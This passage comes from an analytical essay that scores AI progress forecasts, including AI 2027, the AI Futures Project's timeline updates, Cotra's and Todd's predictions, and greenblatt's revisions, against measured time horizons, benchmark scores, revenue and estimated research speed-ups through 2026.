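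The mathematical results look like a threshold of this sort. AI models solved famous problems in quite different fields within months of one another, after people had failed for decades. Different companies also reached the same result at about the same time. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its version. Near-simultaneous discovery would be likely if the leading models had all just become good enough.

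Smale's list also cannot show whether the rate is still rising. Four solutions in five months is more than 60 times the old pace, but only ten problems are left, and some, such as P versus NP, may be far harder than those already solved. Companies chose to use computing power on famous problems, so part of the jump came from the effort they put in.

Vulnerabilities are better evidence of a rising rate, because there are tens of thousands of them and the pace roughly doubled within 2026. But more people were also using AI to search, and each new model may find flaws in old code that earlier models missed. The number of those flaws is limited, so if AI is mostly clearing a backlog, disclosures should eventually fall, except for flaws in newly written software. Dividing discoveries by the computing power used to find them would help to distinguish the effect of better AI from that of more searching,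 but the public databases do not record how much was used.

The algorithm series matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a better training method helps to build the next model, while a proof about prime numbers probably does not. The closest public test is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Progress has been more regular since September 2025, and some of it may come from uncredited AI contributions. The five contributions openly credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the total.

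Secrecy only partly explains this, since anyone can enter the contest with a public model. But Anthropic limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models, so public entrants may not have the tools that Anthropic's own researchers use. Large gains on a single component can also matter little overall. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that searches for better algorithms, made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%.

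## Forecasts tested against outcomes

Analysts can usually find a curve that fits existing data, but they can't adjust a dated forecast to fit later results, so a forecast is a harder test. AI progress exceeded most forecasts made in 2025 but fell short of the best-known faster-than-exponential curve.

A forecast can miss even if its growth curve is right, because it also depends on a starting value, an initial growth rate and a way to measure the result, any of which can be wrong. An outcome can distinguish between two curves only if their predictions clearly differ for the date it is measured.

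Most forecasts start from a measured value, so measurement errors matter mainly when they affect new models more than old ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less.

### The two curves behind AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later because they thought AI might take much longer.

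In the supporting forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They gave similar odds to exponential growth and to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both curves started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

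The choice of curve changed the forecast date by about three years. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of 10 working years on METR's tasks, about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The exponential reaches that horizon in spring 2031, and the accelerating curve reaches it in spring 2028. Neither date allows for AI's help with research.

A graph published with the scenario showed the accelerating curve reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes that August, one forum commenter called it strong evidence against the curve, since the horizon would have to grow almost tenfold in under five months. One of the scenario's authors replied that the graph showed a simplified version of the model. The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, later acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that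 the graph contained an error.

The table shows the 80% horizons implied by the published starting values, and a steady exponential with the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026. Where METR's 80% figure is unavailable, the last column shows the 50% horizon divided by 4 to 6, the usual ratio between the two.

| Date | Doubles every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doubles every 3.6 months | Leading model |
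|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 32 minutes | 33 minutes | 39 minutes | 25 minutes |
| November 2025 | 51 minutes | 54 minutes | 70 minutes | 53–80 minutes |
| April 2026 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 3 hours |
| September 2026 | 4 hours | 7 hours | 8 hours | 7–10 hours |
| December 2026 | 6 hours | 16 hours | 14 hours | – |
| December 2027 | 40 hours | 1,500 hours | 144 hours | – |

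GPT-5's result was good evidence against the 4-hour graph but almost no evidence for or against the 10% rule. The horizons predicted by the rule and the slower exponential for that August differed by one minute, while the 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes.

By September 2026, the slower exponential was too low, while the accelerating curve and the faster exponential both fit the results. Their forecasts stay close until the end of the year but differ tenfold by December 2027. The comparison is rough because METR's revised tasks lengthened the measured time horizons of newer models.

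But the 10% rule with these starting values was too slow to match the scenario's dates. The AI Futures Project therefore also checked a central path among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. At the start of 2026, the measured horizon was advancing along that path at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The path reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026, while the present trend leads to about 14 hours. Even if METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra were half the true value, the path would still be several times too high.

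The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Overall, the group judged that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026 it had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

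The forecasters had begun changing their dates before there was much new evidence about AI. In May 2025, Lifland corrected the time-horizon model after outside criticism, and its median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved the median by 13 months. Lifland also replaced the fixed odds of acceleration with odds that rise as tasks get longer.

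The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive work moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. Kokotajlo explained that events were going somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario.

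Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over 2 hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would now probably require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

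The revisions changed direction in 2026. The table gives median dates for an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Both figures were longer than the 3.6 months METR later reported. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. Reaching the lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which at four months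 each brings the date forward by about half a year. No measurement could confirm either threshold, so part of the revision was a change of judgement.

### Why the forecasters looked beyond time horizons

By August the group wanted a guide that depended less on such judgements, for two reasons given in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They did not know which time horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagreed strongly about how much easier each doubling gets, and this one parameter could change the predicted date enormously. A forum commenter set it so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, and found that the group's model then predicted an automated coder in 2042.

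Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolated the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

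Counting from August 2026, this gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it includes AI's effect on research and lets the uplift grow somewhat faster than exponentially. Changing the assumed curvature still moves the date much less than it does in forecasts of time horizons, because the target is only about four doublings away.

However, present uplift is much harder to measure than the time horizon. METR's flawed second trial suggested an uplift of at most 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported 4.

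The second replacement was revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters had to guess how much revenue would correspond to an automated coder, and they acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sells.

All three guides gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

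### The speed-up the model did not expect

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

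A rough calculation with the weights used earlier shows why it seemed so unlikely. If coding is half of research work, labour and experiments matter equally, and software supplies 55% of AI progress, then doubling coding speed makes software progress 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as fast and overall progress only 1.1 times as fast. An overall speed-up of 1.7 requires about five times as much effective research labour, far more than the twofold coding uplift Kokotajlo estimated would provide.

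The miss is evidence against the August model, but weaker evidence than the 4% figure suggests, because METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, with AI responsible for only part of it. The forecasters tested several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

In November they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. This is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

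| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research judgement keeps improving at its recent pace | July to September 2027 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Only the full model includes further acceleration from automation. The first method assumes the pace stays constant from now on and still reaches the milestone in 2027. A lasting trend break could therefore lead to very early dates without continuing acceleration. The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

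All the November dates are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group adopted a similar condition in August, after noticing that its forecasters had made different assumptions. If companies or governments hold AI back and the milestone does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will be very hard to score, but it will not have been refuted.

Some readers thought the group had shifted its forecast too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's finding is about automating AI research and cannot show how quickly such AI would master other work, where data may be harder to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and noted that small changes in acceleration can shift the date greatly. The group's own revisions support that caution, since its medians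 moved two or more years later in 2025 and then earlier by at least as much in 2026.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

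Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra gave less weight to the exact figure than to the model's results on 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, 14 of which it solved at least some of the time. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

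The estimated horizon more than doubled in ten weeks, to 12 hours, but this does not establish that growth had sharply accelerated. The estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which easily includes the 8 or 9 hours that a steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given by then.

The same steady rate, applied from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, gives a horizon of about 65 hours at the end of December, far above Cotra's January median and well below her March guess. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September reached the 80th percentile of her January forecast. That forecast was therefore too low even if growth never accelerated during 2026, and her March correction may have gone too far.

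### Todd's score sheet

Cotra's January error was common. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results and found that almost everyone had expected too little AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, missed by the most. AI researchers did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
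|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

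Forecasters also overestimated some measures of progress. In a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Todd's own median forecast for revenue at the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, will probably prove too high as well.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in nine months. Capability need not have accelerated to produce this rise, because benchmark scores follow an S-curve and rise fastest in the middle. Models that improve at a steady 15 index points a year gain about 11 points in nine months, which is enough to go from 40% to 94% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.28 per point. Todd says his forecasts were low partly because he overlooked the S-curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as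 going from 10% to 20%.

### What a beaten forecast shows

Todd's other explanation was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. The new pace continued. He says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration, but his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected the first two mistakes.

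If a forecast assumes that the time horizon will keep doubling every 7 months, but it starts doubling every 3.6 months, the forecast will fall further behind every month, even if the new pace is steady.

| Months after the forecast | Predicted growth | Actual growth | Actual relative to predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8 times |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 3.1 times |
| 24 | 11-fold | 102-fold | 9.4 times |

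Both columns are exponential, so the gap between them would grow even without acceleration. The number of forecasters who missed also adds little to the case, because they all faced the same change of pace. Hundreds of forecasts that extended the old trend amount to little more than one test of it.

Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers forecast that models solving tasks without writing out their reasoning would reach a 50% horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a range that includes the forecast value more than three years early. Progress on this measure may have accelerated, but the estimate comes from one model close to the limit of the test, so it could also reflect a single jump or a trend line that gave too much weight to the slow early years.

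If progress were compounding, forecasters who had already adopted the faster pace would keep underestimating it. So far the results are mixed. Todd's forecast of a 6-hour 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was roughly on track in October, and Cotra's revised guess looks too high. But the August model did not predict a 1.7-fold speed-up, which points toward compounding, as does Greenblatt's change of mind. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.
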